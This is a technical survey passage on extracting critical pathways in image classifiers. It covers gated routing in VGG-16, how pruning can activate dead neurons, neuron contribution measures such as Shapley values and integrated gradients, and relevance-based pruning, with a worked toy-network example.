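*Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) replaces the yes-or-no mask with adjustable gates. Each channel in the convolutional layers gets one gate, a number λ that multiplies the channel's whole output. VGG-16 has about 4,000 gates. A gate can take any value from zero upwards, so gradient descent can adjust it while the network's own weights stay fixed. The method is called distillation guided routing, after knowledge distillation, in which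 a small network learns to copy the output probabilities of a larger one.

Write p_i for the probability that the full network gives to class i, and q_i for the probability that the gated network gives to it. The gates minimise

−Σ_i p_i · log q_i + γ · Σ |λ|

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the gated network's probabilities match the original ones. The second is an L1 penalty, equal to γ = 0.05 times the sum of all the gates. It pushes small gates toward zero as strongly as large ones, so it can close a gate completely. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so the method also finds a pathway for a wrong prediction.

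For one image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the full network, and record its probabilities and its top class.
2. Set every gate to 1, which leaves the network unchanged.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each gate and take one step of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9.
4. Move any gate that has left the range from 0 to 10 back to the nearest end of it.
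5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 30 steps, always on the same image.
6. Among the steps at which the top class was still the original one, choose the gates with the lowest loss. If there were none, reset all gates to 1, so that the whole network counts as the pathway.

Channels whose gates are above zero are the "critical nodes", and linking them from layer to layer gives the critical data routing path.

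At the first step, the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the cross-entropy is already at its minimum. Only the penalty moves the gates, and they all begin to close at the same rate. After that, the more closing a gate would change the probabilities, the further open it stays. With these settings, a gate moved only by the penalty takes 29 steps to go from 1 to 0. The limit of 30 steps is barely long enough, so some gates still open at the end might have closed with more steps.

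The upper limit of 10 lets the method amplify channels as well as remove them. Wang and colleagues allow gates above 1 to compensate for the changed inputs that later layers receive, and they describe 10 as a loose bound for numerical stability. But a channel with a gate of 3 passes on three times its computed activation, so the result differs from the original network by more than its missing parts. The method excludes negative gates because reversing an activation would drastically change what later layers receive. Large positive gates raise the same concern to a lesser degree.

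### What routing found in VGG-16

The main experiments used VGG-16 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true class is among the five classes the network rates most probable.

| Method | Channels kept | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 100% | 89.99% |
| Distillation guided routing | 13.51% | 88.54% |
| Removing the smallest weights first | 89.23% | 85.42% |
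| Removing the smallest activations first | 88.77% | 84.85% |

Top-1 accuracy was 70.79% in every row because each method accepts only pathways that leave the top class unchanged. The top-5 figure is more informative because it shows that pathways with under a seventh of the channels also preserve much of the ranking below the top class.

The two simpler methods are weak baselines. They remove 2% of the remaining channels each round, stop as soon as the top class changes, and cannot restore or rescale a channel. The comparison shows that optimising the gates gives much sparser pathways, but not that the channels in those pathways are the ones that produced the original prediction.

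In their supplementary material, Wang and colleagues apply the same settings to two other image classifiers. AlexNet kept 22.43% of its channels, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 78.65% to 77.21%. ResNet-50 kept 12.02%, and its accuracy fell more, from 92.58% to 89.14%. ResNet-50 had gates only at the ends of its 16 blocks, so the 12.02% figure excludes channels inside the blocks.

A separate test switched off critical channels in the original network and left all the others at their normal values. Turning off the 1% of critical channels with the largest gates cut top-1 accuracy by 33.84% and top-5 accuracy by 26.92%. Those channels were 0.13% of the total, or five or six per image. Turning off all the critical channels brought accuracy close to zero. This is the best evidence in the paper that a large gate marks a channel the prediction depended on, because the other channels were not rescaled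 to compensate for the loss.

Wang and colleagues also described each image by its full list of gate values. They grouped photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, by how similar their gate values were. One group had side views of the fish, another had squatting anglers holding their catch, and a third had harder cases, including a photograph turned on its side. In a survey covering 100 classes, people found the gate-based groups more consistent in 52% of comparisons, against 22% for groups based on the activations of a late layer. An older method with about 13 million gates did nearly as well as the new one (35% against 38%).

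The gates also helped detect adversarial images, which have tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. When an attacker altered an image of a tabby cat so that VGG-16 classified it as a car wheel, its pathway in the later layers diverged from the original image's and came to resemble those of real car wheels. A detector trained on the gates from one real and one altered image per class scored 0.905, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pathways were hard to tell apart when the attacker's target was a similar class, such as a tiger cat.

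This application led to further work. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists several later ways of extracting critical paths, including one for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a network. However, a detector only needs the gates to differ consistently between normal and altered images, so it can succeed even if the gates don't trace the route that led to the output. For an explanation, the gates must trace that route. Zhang and colleagues also note that someone still has to interpret critical nodes, just as with heatmaps.

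### One pathway for a whole class

Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, look for a pathway for each class, mainly to make networks smaller. They used a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They kept all filters in the early layers, because these respond to colours and edges that every class needs. In the last six convolutional layers, they scored each filter for the class by multiplying its average activation by the size of the gradient from the filter to the class output. They kept only the top 10% in each of these layers, or 52 filters out of 512.

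The resulting network only has to accept images of its own class and reject the others. Without retraining, but with the output layer's biases set to zero, the ten networks accepted on average 98.6% of images of their own class and 11.0% of images of other classes. If all ten classes are equally common, there are nine images of other classes for every one of the right class, so about half of the accepted images would be wrong. Still, a filter set chosen this way clearly retains most of what the network needs to recognise the class.

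Other methods also find class pathways. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) extracts a path for each training image and merges the paths within each class. *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork* (Wang, Hu and Su, 2019) directly extracts one compressed subnetwork per class.

### How pruning can wake dead neurons

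Khakzar and colleagues object that a subnetwork can give the right output without containing the neurons that originally produced it. Removing an active neuron changes the sums in the next layer, so a neuron it was holding below zero can become active and produce the output instead. They call a pathway undesirable if it contains neurons that were dead in the original run and became active only because of the pruning. Such a pathway doesn't reflect how the network encoded the input.

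This happens easily in the small network. Its five hidden neurons allow 32 masks, and seven of these give an output of exactly 3 for x = (2, 1, 1). Four of the 32 masks are enough to show the problem.

| Neurons kept | k1 | k2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| h1, h2, k1 | 3 | removed | 3 |
| h1, k1 | 2 | removed | 2 |
| h3, k2 | removed | 3 | 3 |

The smallest set that gives 3 is {h3, k2}, the only pair that does. But k2 was dead in the original run, so neither neuron contributed to the output. Removing h1 activates k2, which happens to produce the right number. The pathway that actually produced the output, {h1, h2, k1}, has three neurons, so it scores worse on the pruning objective.

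The mistake also affects which input features appear responsible for the output. The pruned network's output is 3 · x3, so x3 appears responsible for the whole output, although its relevance in the full network was zero. Raising x3 from 1 to 1.1 would raise the pruned network's output to 3.3 but leave the full network's output at 3.

To show that this can happen in a real network, Khakzar and colleagues built a greedy algorithm that looks for bad pathways on purpose. It repeats two steps:

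- Score every neuron by |a · ∂f/∂a|, its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to it, ignoring the sign. This approximates how much the output would change without the neuron.
- Remove the neuron with the lowest score that isn't zero.

The exception for zero scores causes the problem. It makes the algorithm keep dead neurons, which should be removed first, and remove weakly contributing active neurons instead. Removing those active neurons can make the dead ones become active.

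In the small network, the first scores are 3 for k1, 2 for h1, 1 for h2 and 0 for both h3 and k2. The algorithm removes h2, and the output falls to 2. Now h1 and k1 are tied at 2. If the algorithm removes h1 next, k2 becomes active and the output returns to 3, all of which comes through h3 and k2.

Khakzar and colleagues ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, removing neurons until 10% were left. About 69% of the neurons in the resulting pathways were originally dead. This proves that the objective permits bad pathways in a full-sized network, but gives little indication of how often an algorithm that isn't designed to find them would produce one.

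Work on untrained networks gives another reason not to trust a mask just because its output is right. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that deleting a well-chosen set of weights from a network with random weights gave 80% accuracy on MNIST, where chance is about 10%. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues gave each random weight a score, used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and trained the scores without changing the weights. A subnetwork they found this way in a large random network matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

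Nobody had trained those weights to recognise anything, so the ability must have come from the search for a mask. Ramanujan and colleagues give a rough argument for why this is possible. If each of S subnetworks has a tiny probability q of performing well, the probability that none does is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. Their masks act on weights and have to work for a whole dataset. A mask for one image only has to reproduce one set of output probabilities, which is much easier, so many more masks should succeed. In line with this, Khakzar and colleagues found that different pruning methods selected pathways that didn't overlap, and concluded that many pathways satisfy the objective.

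### Why it matters that the gates start at 1

The objection is right about the objective, but Wang and colleagues started with every gate at 1 and took 30 steps, so they did not search all possible masks. Khakzar and colleagues tested this version too, on the same 1,000 images and again keeping 10% of the neurons, and found that about 8% of the neurons in its pathways were dead in the original run. When they started the gates at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways were further from the neurons that were active in the original run.

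The small network suggests why. Suppose each of its five hidden neurons has a gate, and the loss is the squared difference from the original output plus a small penalty on the gates. With all gates at 1, k2 is dead, so small changes to its gate or h3's gate don't affect the output. Only the penalty acts on those two gates, and it closes them. Meanwhile, h1's gate closes no faster than h3's, because the squared-difference term opposes closing it, so h1 keeps k2 below zero and gradient descent in small steps never reaches the route through k2.

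With random gates, k2 starts out active whenever 3 times h3's gate is greater than 4 times h1's gate, which happens in three out of eight random starts. The search can then settle on h3 and k2, even though the original run did not use them.

Starting the gates at 1 leads to a different solution but does not fix the objective. The pathway {h3, k2} still has the lowest penalty for an output of exactly 3, with two gates at 1 and a total of 2. With this start, given enough steps, h2's gate closes as well, because h1 supplies twice as much to k1 for the same increase in its gate. The gates on h1 and k1 rise to about 1.22 to compensate, for a total of about 2.45. The resulting pathway, {h1, k1}, contains only neurons that mattered, but it omits h2, which supplied a third of the output. Without rescaling, h1 and k1 would give an output of only 2.

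Gates that start at 1 also did better in Khakzar and colleagues' other checks. Their pathways overlapped noticeably with those the researchers selected by contribution, while pathways from randomly started gates did not. The remaining results are striking but come from individual examples. The researchers restricted the network to a pathway of 2% of its neurons, found for a photograph of figs, and generated the image that maximised the response. The random start and the greedy algorithm produced something like noise, and of the pruning methods, only starting the gates at 1 avoided this. For a picture of a bird, the top neuron that this method found in the last convolutional layer responded to feathers, while the top neurons from the other pruning methods had nothing to do with the picture.

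The earlier test by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Switching off a dead channel in the original network changes nothing, so the five or six channels whose removal cut accuracy by a third can't have been mostly dead. The evidence supports the view that the largest gates mark channels that mattered. It gives less support to treating the whole 13.51% as the route to the prediction, since some of those channels may have become active only during pruning and others may be included because of rescaling. Wang and colleagues did not discuss the choice of starting value, although much depends on it.

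To fix this, Khakzar and colleagues select neurons by their contribution in the original run, where a dead neuron scores zero. Work on language models has largely kept the pruning objective. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) applies it to the connections between components, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) still uses masks with an L1 penalty as a baseline. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) optimises the selection under random and adversarially chosen masks, so that the result doesn't depend on one particular way of removing everything else. Such a check would catch the false route in the small network. Restoring h1 alongside h3 and k2 makes k2 dead again and drops the output from 3 to 0, whereas {h1, h2, k1} gives 3 whether h3 and k2 are absent, partly restored or fully restored.

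## Choosing a pathway by each neuron's contribution

Selecting neurons by their contribution in the original run leaves the network intact, so no dead neuron can become active during selection. The difficulty is then how to measure contribution, because different neurons can matter under different reasonable definitions of a neuron's effect.

### Marginal contribution, the Shapley value and integrated gradients

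Let F(a) be the network's output as a function of the activations a in one layer. A neuron's marginal contribution is the difference that zeroing it makes:

marginal contribution of j = F(a) − F(a with a_j = 0)

Measuring each neuron's contribution exactly takes one extra run of the network per neuron. It also tests each neuron only while all the others are present. If two neurons detect the same thing and either is enough on its own, zeroing just one changes nothing, so both score zero.

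The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by varying which other neurons are present. Start with the whole layer at zero and add its neurons one at a time, in some order, noting how much the output changes when neuron j enters. The average of that change over all possible orders is j's Shapley value. With N neurons in the layer, the formula is

φ_j = Σ_C [ |C|! · (N − |C| − 1)! / N! ] · ( F(C ∪ {j}) − F(C) )

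C runs over every coalition, meaning every set of neurons in the layer that doesn't include j. F(C) is the output when the neurons in C have their original activations and the rest of the layer is set to zero. The fraction in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the neurons in C come before j.

Khakzar and colleagues favour the Shapley value because it is the only definition of contribution that satisfies a set of desirable axioms. Under two of these, a neuron that never changes the output scores zero, and two neurons that always have the same effect score the same. They prove that marginal contribution also satisfies these two. However, the Shapley values of a layer's neurons always add up to F(a) − F(0), the output minus the output when the whole layer is set to zero, and marginal contributions need not.

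The obstacle is cost. A neuron in a layer of N has 2^(N−1) coalitions, which for a layer with 512 channels is 2^511. Integrated gradients is a cheaper method. It scales the activations of the layer together from zero up to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way:

c_j = a_j · ∫₀¹ ∂F(α·a)/∂a_j dα

These scores also add up to F(a) − F(0), a property called completeness. With zero as the starting point, they equal the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends Shapley's definition to players who can participate partially. But the method only uses states in which every neuron is present to the same degree, so it never removes one neuron while keeping another.

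### NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad

The two selection rules of Khakzar and colleagues approximate these quantities. NeuronMCT, short for marginal contribution with a Taylor approximation, uses the same score as their greedy pruning algorithm:

|a_j · ∂f/∂a_j|

One forward and one backward pass give this score for every neuron. The approximation assumes that the output keeps changing at its current rate as the neuron's activation goes to zero. The earlier *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also discarded the neurons that contributed least to a single prediction, so that they would not interfere with the attribution.

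NeuronIntGrad applies integrated gradients to the neurons of each layer, with a baseline of zero and 50 steps. The published formula scales only the neuron's own activation. Taken literally, it would give the neuron's exact marginal contribution, because integrating the gradient along that activation recovers the total change in output. But Khakzar and colleagues also rely on completeness, which holds in general only if all the layer's activations are scaled together.

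Both rules multiply by a_j, so a dead neuron, one with a_j = 0, scores zero. Its Shapley value is also zero. Removing neuron j means setting a_j to zero, so if a_j is already zero, removing j doesn't change the next layer's sums, z_k = Σ_i a_i · w_ik + b_k, whichever other neurons in the layer are present. All later activations then stay the same too. Therefore F(C ∪ {j}) = F(C) for every coalition C, and j's Shapley value, which is an average of the differences F(C ∪ {j}) − F(C), is zero.

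The proof depends on forming coalitions within a single layer. Removing h1 from the small network does not affect h2 or h3, which are in the same layer, but it does activate k2 in the layer above. If all five hidden neurons were players in one game and activations were recomputed for each coalition, k2 would have a Shapley value of 0.5 for x = (2, 1, 1), because h3 and k2 together produce an output of 3 when h1 is absent. The claim that dead neurons contribute nothing therefore depends partly on how one sets up the game. The layer-by-layer version is sensible if the aim is to describe the original run.

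### What happens when h1 goes to zero

For x = (2, 1, 1), the first hidden layer has activations (2, 1, 1) and the output is 3. The measures give its neurons these scores:

| Measure | h1 | h2 | h3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Exact marginal contribution | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

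Zeroing h1 raises the output from 3 to 4, just as zeroing x1 does, although the gradient predicts a drop of 2. As h1 falls from 2 to 1.5, k1 falls with it and the output drops to 2.5. At that point the sum of k2, which is 3 − 2·h1, reaches zero. Below it, each further unit taken off h1 lowers k1 by one and raises k2 by two, so the output climbs, reaching 4 when h1 is zero. The gradient therefore predicts the effect of reducing h1 by up to a quarter, but not the effect of removing it.

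Integrated gradients makes the same mistake, even though it covers the whole range from zero. It scales all the layer's activations together, so h1 is always twice h3 and k2's sum stays negative throughout. In any ReLU network without biases, scaling one layer by α scales every later activation by α, so no neuron switches on or off, the gradient never changes, and the result equals activation times gradient. In networks with biases, the two can differ.

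The Shapley value does account for k2. If h1 enters before h3, it adds 2. If it enters after h3, it adds 2 through k1 but removes the 3 that k2 was supplying, for a net effect of −1. Each case covers half of the orders, so the average is 0.5. h3 adds 3 if it enters before h1 and nothing if it enters after, so its average is 1.5.

Khakzar and colleagues justify NeuronIntGrad as an approximation of the Shapley value. It approximates that value poorly in this layer, but is arguably a better guide to the original run. The exact Shapley value ranks h3 first, although h3's only connection leads to a dead neuron. This happens because half of the orders add h3 before h1, which creates the same altered situation that distorts the results of pruning. If one keeps three of the five hidden neurons, NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad both select {h1, h2, k1}, the pathway that produced the output, whereas the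 exact Shapley values select {h2, h3, k1}.

h1 is the most important neuron in its layer by two of the measures and the least important by the Shapley value. Its exact marginal contribution is negative, so the output would be higher without it. A claim that a neuron is "critical" therefore needs to name the measure used.

### Neurons that lower the output

NeuronMCT takes the absolute value of its score, so a neuron that strongly lowers the output ranks as high as one that strongly raises it. The formula for NeuronIntGrad keeps the sign, which puts inhibitory neurons at the bottom of the ranking. (One of the paper's proofs does refer to the absolute value of the NeuronIntGrad score, so the treatment of the sign isn't entirely clear.)

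NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad differ for x = (1, 1, 1), where k2 is active and activation times gradient gives (−1, 1, 3). NeuronMCT scores the layer (1, 1, 3), so h1 ties with h2. NeuronIntGrad keeps the −1 and ranks h1 last. Leaving h1 out is reasonable when explaining what made the output as high as it is, but a pathway meant to show what the output depended on should include h1, since the output would have been 4 without it.

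Neither rule detects inhibition that completely silences a neuron, because neither gradient nor relevance passes through a dead neuron. With x = (2, 1, 1), h1's score of 2 comes entirely from its connection to k1. Without that connection, both rules would give h1 a score of zero, even though zeroing h1 would raise the output from 1 to 4. A pathway chosen by either rule can therefore include the neurons that supplied evidence for a class but omit those that completely suppressed a competing signal.

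### Comparing scores from different layers

Both rules rank all the neurons of a network in one list, and keep those above a cut-off. This requires a score in an early layer to mean the same as an equal score in a late one. For NeuronIntGrad, Khakzar and colleagues argue that completeness makes the scores directly comparable. For every layer i,

Σ_j c_j = f(x) − f(x with layer i at zero)

The last term, however, depends on the layer, because it is the output that the biases after that layer would produce by themselves. If k1 had a bias of 1, the output for x = (2, 1, 1) would be 4. Zeroing the second hidden layer would give an output of 0, so its scores would add up to 4. Zeroing the first would leave k1 with only its bias and give an output of 1, so that layer's scores would add up to 3. Without biases, the totals for the two layers would be equal.

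Even if the scores in every layer added up to the same total, individual neurons' scores would not be directly comparable, because layers differ in size. The first convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 64 channels with 224 × 224 units each, and the last has 512 channels with 14 × 14 units each. With equal totals, the average score of a single unit would be 32 times smaller in the first layer than in the last, but the average score of a whole channel would be eight times larger. Whether early layers look unimportant therefore depends partly on whether a neuron means a unit or a channel. A fixed total also doesn't limit the individual scores, since large positive and negative ones can cancel.

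The ranking is still meaningful because every score is an amount of output. If a layer's contribution is divided among a million units, each unit does matter less. But a pathway with few neurons in the early layers is not evidence that those layers contributed little.

The argument for NeuronMCT is that a marginal contribution is by definition a change in the output, so it needs no adjustment. This is true of the exact marginal contribution, but not always of the approximation. The approximation is exact in the last hidden layer, where the output is a weighted sum, but can be far off in earlier layers, which have more ReLUs above them. In the small network, it is accurate for k1 and k2 but wrong for h1.

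Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) provide some evidence in *Pruning by Explaining* that this matters in practice. They pruned image classifiers with several scores, including a Taylor score closely related to NeuronMCT. The Taylor, gradient and weight scores all did substantially worse unless the researchers first normalised them within each layer. Without that step, some runs ended early because the pruning had cut every connection between input and output. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) avoids comparing layers by sorting scores within each layer and removing the same share of neurons from each, but this assumes that every layer has the same proportion of dispensable neurons.

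### How much the selected pathways overlap

Khakzar and colleagues compare pathways by their Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both pathways divided by the number in at least one. In the small network, {h1, h2, k1} and {h2, h3, k1} share two of their four distinct neurons, so their similarity is 0.5. Two random selections, each containing 10% of a large network's neurons, would have a similarity of about 0.05, so a low value can still be well above chance.

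On VGG-16, the pathways from NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad differ mostly in the early layers and become more alike towards the final ones. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since the two scores are identical in the last hidden layer apart from the sign, and earlier layers have more biases above them that can make the scores differ. Routing with gates that start at 1 remains the only pruning method whose pathways overlap with these, whether the pathways keep 20%, 10% or 1% of the neurons.

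The fig and bird examples also support selection by contribution. The image generated from all the neurons active on the photograph of figs resembled the whole photograph, while the image generated from only the 2% that contributed most showed just the figs. For the bird, the top neuron under both rules responds to a bird's eye.

### Selecting neurons by relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation also scores every hidden neuron, so it can be used to choose a pathway too. In a ReLU network, a neuron's relevance under the proportional rule equals its activation times its gradient, so the NeuronMCT score is the absolute value of that relevance. Results differ from NeuronMCT when a method uses another propagation rule, keeps the sign, or selects neurons differently.

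*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) selects neurons layer by layer. In each layer, it takes the neurons with the highest positive relevance until their total relevance exceeds a fraction α of the class score. The paper calls the result a critical decision path, though it is a pathway, meaning a union of paths. The number of selected neurons varies with the input, and the method doesn't need to make comparisons between layers.

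However, the selected neurons may not be connected. With x = (1, 1, 1) and α = 0.9, the neurons selected in each layer of the small network must have a total relevance of more than 2.7. In the first hidden layer, h3 has a relevance of 3 by itself, so h1 and h2 are left out. In the second, both k1 and k2 are needed, with relevances of 2 and 1. The pathway includes k1 but neither of the neurons that feed it.

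To test their pathways, Xie and colleagues zeroed the selected neurons, then separately zeroed all the others, and counted how often the predicted class changed. They also measured the average Jaccard similarity between pathways for images of the same class and of different classes. With α = 0.9 they found:

| Network and images | Neurons selected per layer | Predictions changed, pathway zeroed | Predictions changed, rest zeroed | Similarity, same class | Similarity, different classes |
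|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-layer network, MNIST | 17.2% | 97% | 0% | 67.6% | 45.3% |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 36.3% | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 38.0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% | 67.1% | 32.0% |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 38.2% | 100% | 0.2% | 63.2% | 46.1% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 65.9% | 99.9% | 13.2% | 70.9% | 55.8% |

Zeroing a random third of a network might also change most predictions, so the figures for zeroing the neurons outside the pathway are more informative. On the smaller datasets, the network keeps its prediction with over 60% of its neurons zeroed. The result is much weaker on ImageNet photographs, where the pathway takes up two thirds of each layer and zeroing the remaining third still changes 13% of predictions.

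Random selections of the same number of neurons would have a similarity of about 10% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Pathways for different classes have a similarity of 32%, so they share many neurons that seem to serve every class. On ImageNet, random selections would have a similarity of about 49%, not far below the 55.8% measured for different classes.

A better-controlled test divided each pathway into fifths by relevance and zeroed one fifth at a time. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, zeroing the most relevant fifth changed 97.94% of predictions, compared with 22.64% for the least relevant fifth. The fifths are the same size, so the ranking must be informative. For the 12-layer network, zeroing even the most relevant fifth changed only 9.13% of predictions, although zeroing the whole pathway changed all of them. Many neurons in that network can apparently compensate for the loss of others, which individual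 relevance scores don't show.

Xie and colleagues then grouped the pathways within each class. In one group of handwritten fours, for example, the digits looked like nines. For the MNIST network, pathways in the same group had a similarity of 0.708, against 0.381 for pathways in different groups of the same digit. Some gap is inevitable because the grouping algorithm puts similar pathways together. For the ImageNet network, grouping didn't raise the similarity (0.549 before, 0.546 after). Xie and colleagues developed the method for software testing, to measure how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a network's different pathways. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reuses their selection rule to look for the neurons responsible for a network's errors.

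### Relevance as a guide to pruning

Yeom and colleagues prune a network by finding which neurons matter for a whole task. They use the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, so every score is zero or positive. They start the backward pass from 1 instead of the class score, which gives each reference image the same weight however confident the network is. They then add up the relevance in each filter, remove the 5% of filters with the lowest totals, and repeat, with or without retraining in between.

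With retraining, pruning by relevance usually gave the best accuracy for a given number of filters removed, though the margin varied a lot. The other scores in this comparison were normalised within each layer.

| Network and task | Filters removed | Unpruned | Weight size | Taylor | Gradient | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 55% | 88.59% | 82.07% | 83.00% | 82.72% | 83.99% |
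| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.04% | 93.36% | 93.29% | 93.05% | 93.42% |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 55% | 88.28% | 80.17% | 80.26% | 78.71% | 85.38% |
| ResNet-50, sports events | 55% | 96.17% | 88.27% | 87.55% | 86.38% | 94.22% |

Retraining lets a network recover from bad pruning choices, so pruning without it is a stricter test of a score. Yeom and colleagues restricted ImageNet classifiers to three classes and used ten images of each to compute the scores. Relevance outperformed the Taylor score by up to 9.6 percentage points for VGG-16, 61.8 for ResNet-18 and 51.8 for ResNet-50. In telling cats from dogs, accuracy stayed close to 100% as pruning went on, except in 2 of 20 repetitions with VGG-16. In those two, accuracy dropped at around 50–55% pruning and then recovered, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

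In their experiments on toy networks with 3,000 hidden neurons each, the researchers compared the 250 neurons that each score would prune last. The sets chosen by relevance and by the Taylor score overlapped by 31% to 39%. For two of the three datasets, the sets chosen by relevance and by weight size overlapped by only 8% to 9%, when random choice would give 8.3%. Yet pruning by relevance or by weight size preserved the network's decisions well. Two sets of neurons that barely overlap can therefore both appear to be the critical part of a network, even when neither comes from a search for a mask.

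Relevance was also much more stable on these toy networks, which classified computer-generated points in a plane. When the set of ten reference points per class changed, about 93% of the top 250 neurons by relevance stayed the same, compared with roughly half for the Taylor score. This stability is a clear advantage for pruning, but less clearly one for explaining a single prediction, because a pathway specific to an input should change with the input.

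Later work has mostly adjusted the score or the procedure. In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tune the attribution method's settings for pruning and add vision transformers to the comparison. They report higher compression than earlier work at good ImageNet accuracy, and their experiments suggest that transformers have more surplus parameters than convolutional networks. The best settings for pruning don't necessarily give the best heatmaps, so this tuning doesn't show which settings describe a prediction most accurately.

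*An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) addresses the problem that removing filters changes the relevance of those that remain, so a ranking computed once becomes outdated. The small network is an extreme case, since for x = (2, 1, 1), removing h1 raises the relevance of h3 from 0 to 3. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) covers networks that locate objects in images, and lists other uses of relevance in compression, such as deciding how precisely to store each weight.

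*Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) extended relevance-based pruning to language models. Scores for single neurons may be less informative in these models. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) could not localise causal importance to groups smaller than about 100 neurons in the reasoning models it studied, because the effects of individual neurons cancelled out.

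## Input maps from the gradient of a pathway, and how they were tested

A pathway chosen by contribution is a list of hidden neurons, so it does not identify any pixels. Khakzar and colleagues turn the list into an input map that they call the pathway gradient. Each entry in the map is the rate at which the output would change with one pixel if only the neurons in the pathway could change.

### Computing the map

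After selecting a pathway, Khakzar and colleagues freeze every neuron outside it and compute the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels.

In a ReLU network, the ordinary gradient is the sum, over all paths whose neurons are all active, of the product of each path's weights. Freezing a neuron removes every path through it. For x = (2, 1, 1) and the pathway {h1, h2, k1}, the paths from x1 and x2 through k1 remain, each with a product of 1, so the map is (1, 1, 0). The ordinary gradient is the same, because k2 is inactive and h3 leads only to k2. Keeping only {h1, k1} also freezes h2 and changes the map to (1, 0, 0), although x2 contributed a third of the output.

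As with selection by relevance, the chosen neurons may not connect to each other. For x = (1, 1, 1), h3 and k1 have the highest scores under both NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad, but a pathway of just these two contains no complete path, so its map is (0, 0, 0). A large pathway is unlikely to give an all-zero map, but some of its neurons can contribute nothing to the map for the same reason.

Freezing any pathway, even an empty one, leaves the output for the original input unchanged, so a match between the frozen and full networks on that input is no evidence that the pathway is right. Their outputs can differ only when the input changes. For example, with {h1, h2, k1} as the pathway, setting x1 to zero lowers the frozen network's output from 3 to 1 but raises the full network's output to 4.

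Khakzar and colleagues score hidden neurons rather than pixels, mainly because the pixels of an object are correlated. The same definitions of contribution would work for pixels, but removing a single pixel from a picture of a dog wouldn't change an ideal classifier's score, so each pixel would seem unimportant even though the dog as a whole decides the output. Scoring groups of pixels would avoid this, but an image with N pixels has 2^N groups, too many to score. A hidden neuron responds to pixels that tend to occur together, so Khakzar and colleagues use its contribution in place of the group's.

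This is a good argument against removing pixels one at a time from an otherwise complete image. It has also been extended to every coalition of pixels, and so to the Shapley value, but it works less well there. If adding a pixel never changed the score, whichever other pixels were present, then adding all of them one by one wouldn't change it either, and the dog would have no effect. Shapley values must add up to the dog's total effect, so that effect may be spread thinly over many pixels, but it can't disappear.

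### What local linearity adds

The gradient of a deep network can change sharply between two nearly identical inputs, so it is a doubtful explanation. To address this, Khakzar and colleagues prove that the frozen network is locally linear, meaning its gradient is constant within some ball around the input.

A ReLU network is linear wherever no neuron switches between active and dead. The radius of the largest ball without a switch is

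r = min_j |z_j| / ‖∇z_j‖

where z_j is neuron j's sum before ReLU (its pre-activation) and ‖∇z_j‖ is the length of that sum's gradient with respect to the input. The minimum covers all neurons whose gradient isn't zero. Khakzar and colleagues take this formula from earlier work on locally linear networks. For the small network with x = (2, 1, 1), it gives:

| Neuron | Sum before ReLU | Gradient of the sum | Length of the gradient | Distance to a switch |
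|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| h2 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| k1 | 3 | (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| k2 | −1 | (−2, 0, 3) | 3.61 | 0.28 |

The full network is therefore linear within about 0.28 of the input. Freezing h3 and k2 leaves h2 as the neuron closest to switching, so this radius grows to 1.

Khakzar and colleagues prove two propositions. The first is that if every neuron in a pathway is active, the frozen network has a linear ball with a radius above zero. This holds because an active neuron has a positive sum, so none of the distances can be zero. The second is that if NeuronMCT or NeuronIntGrad selects the pathway with a positive cut-off, every neuron in it is active, because dead neurons score zero.

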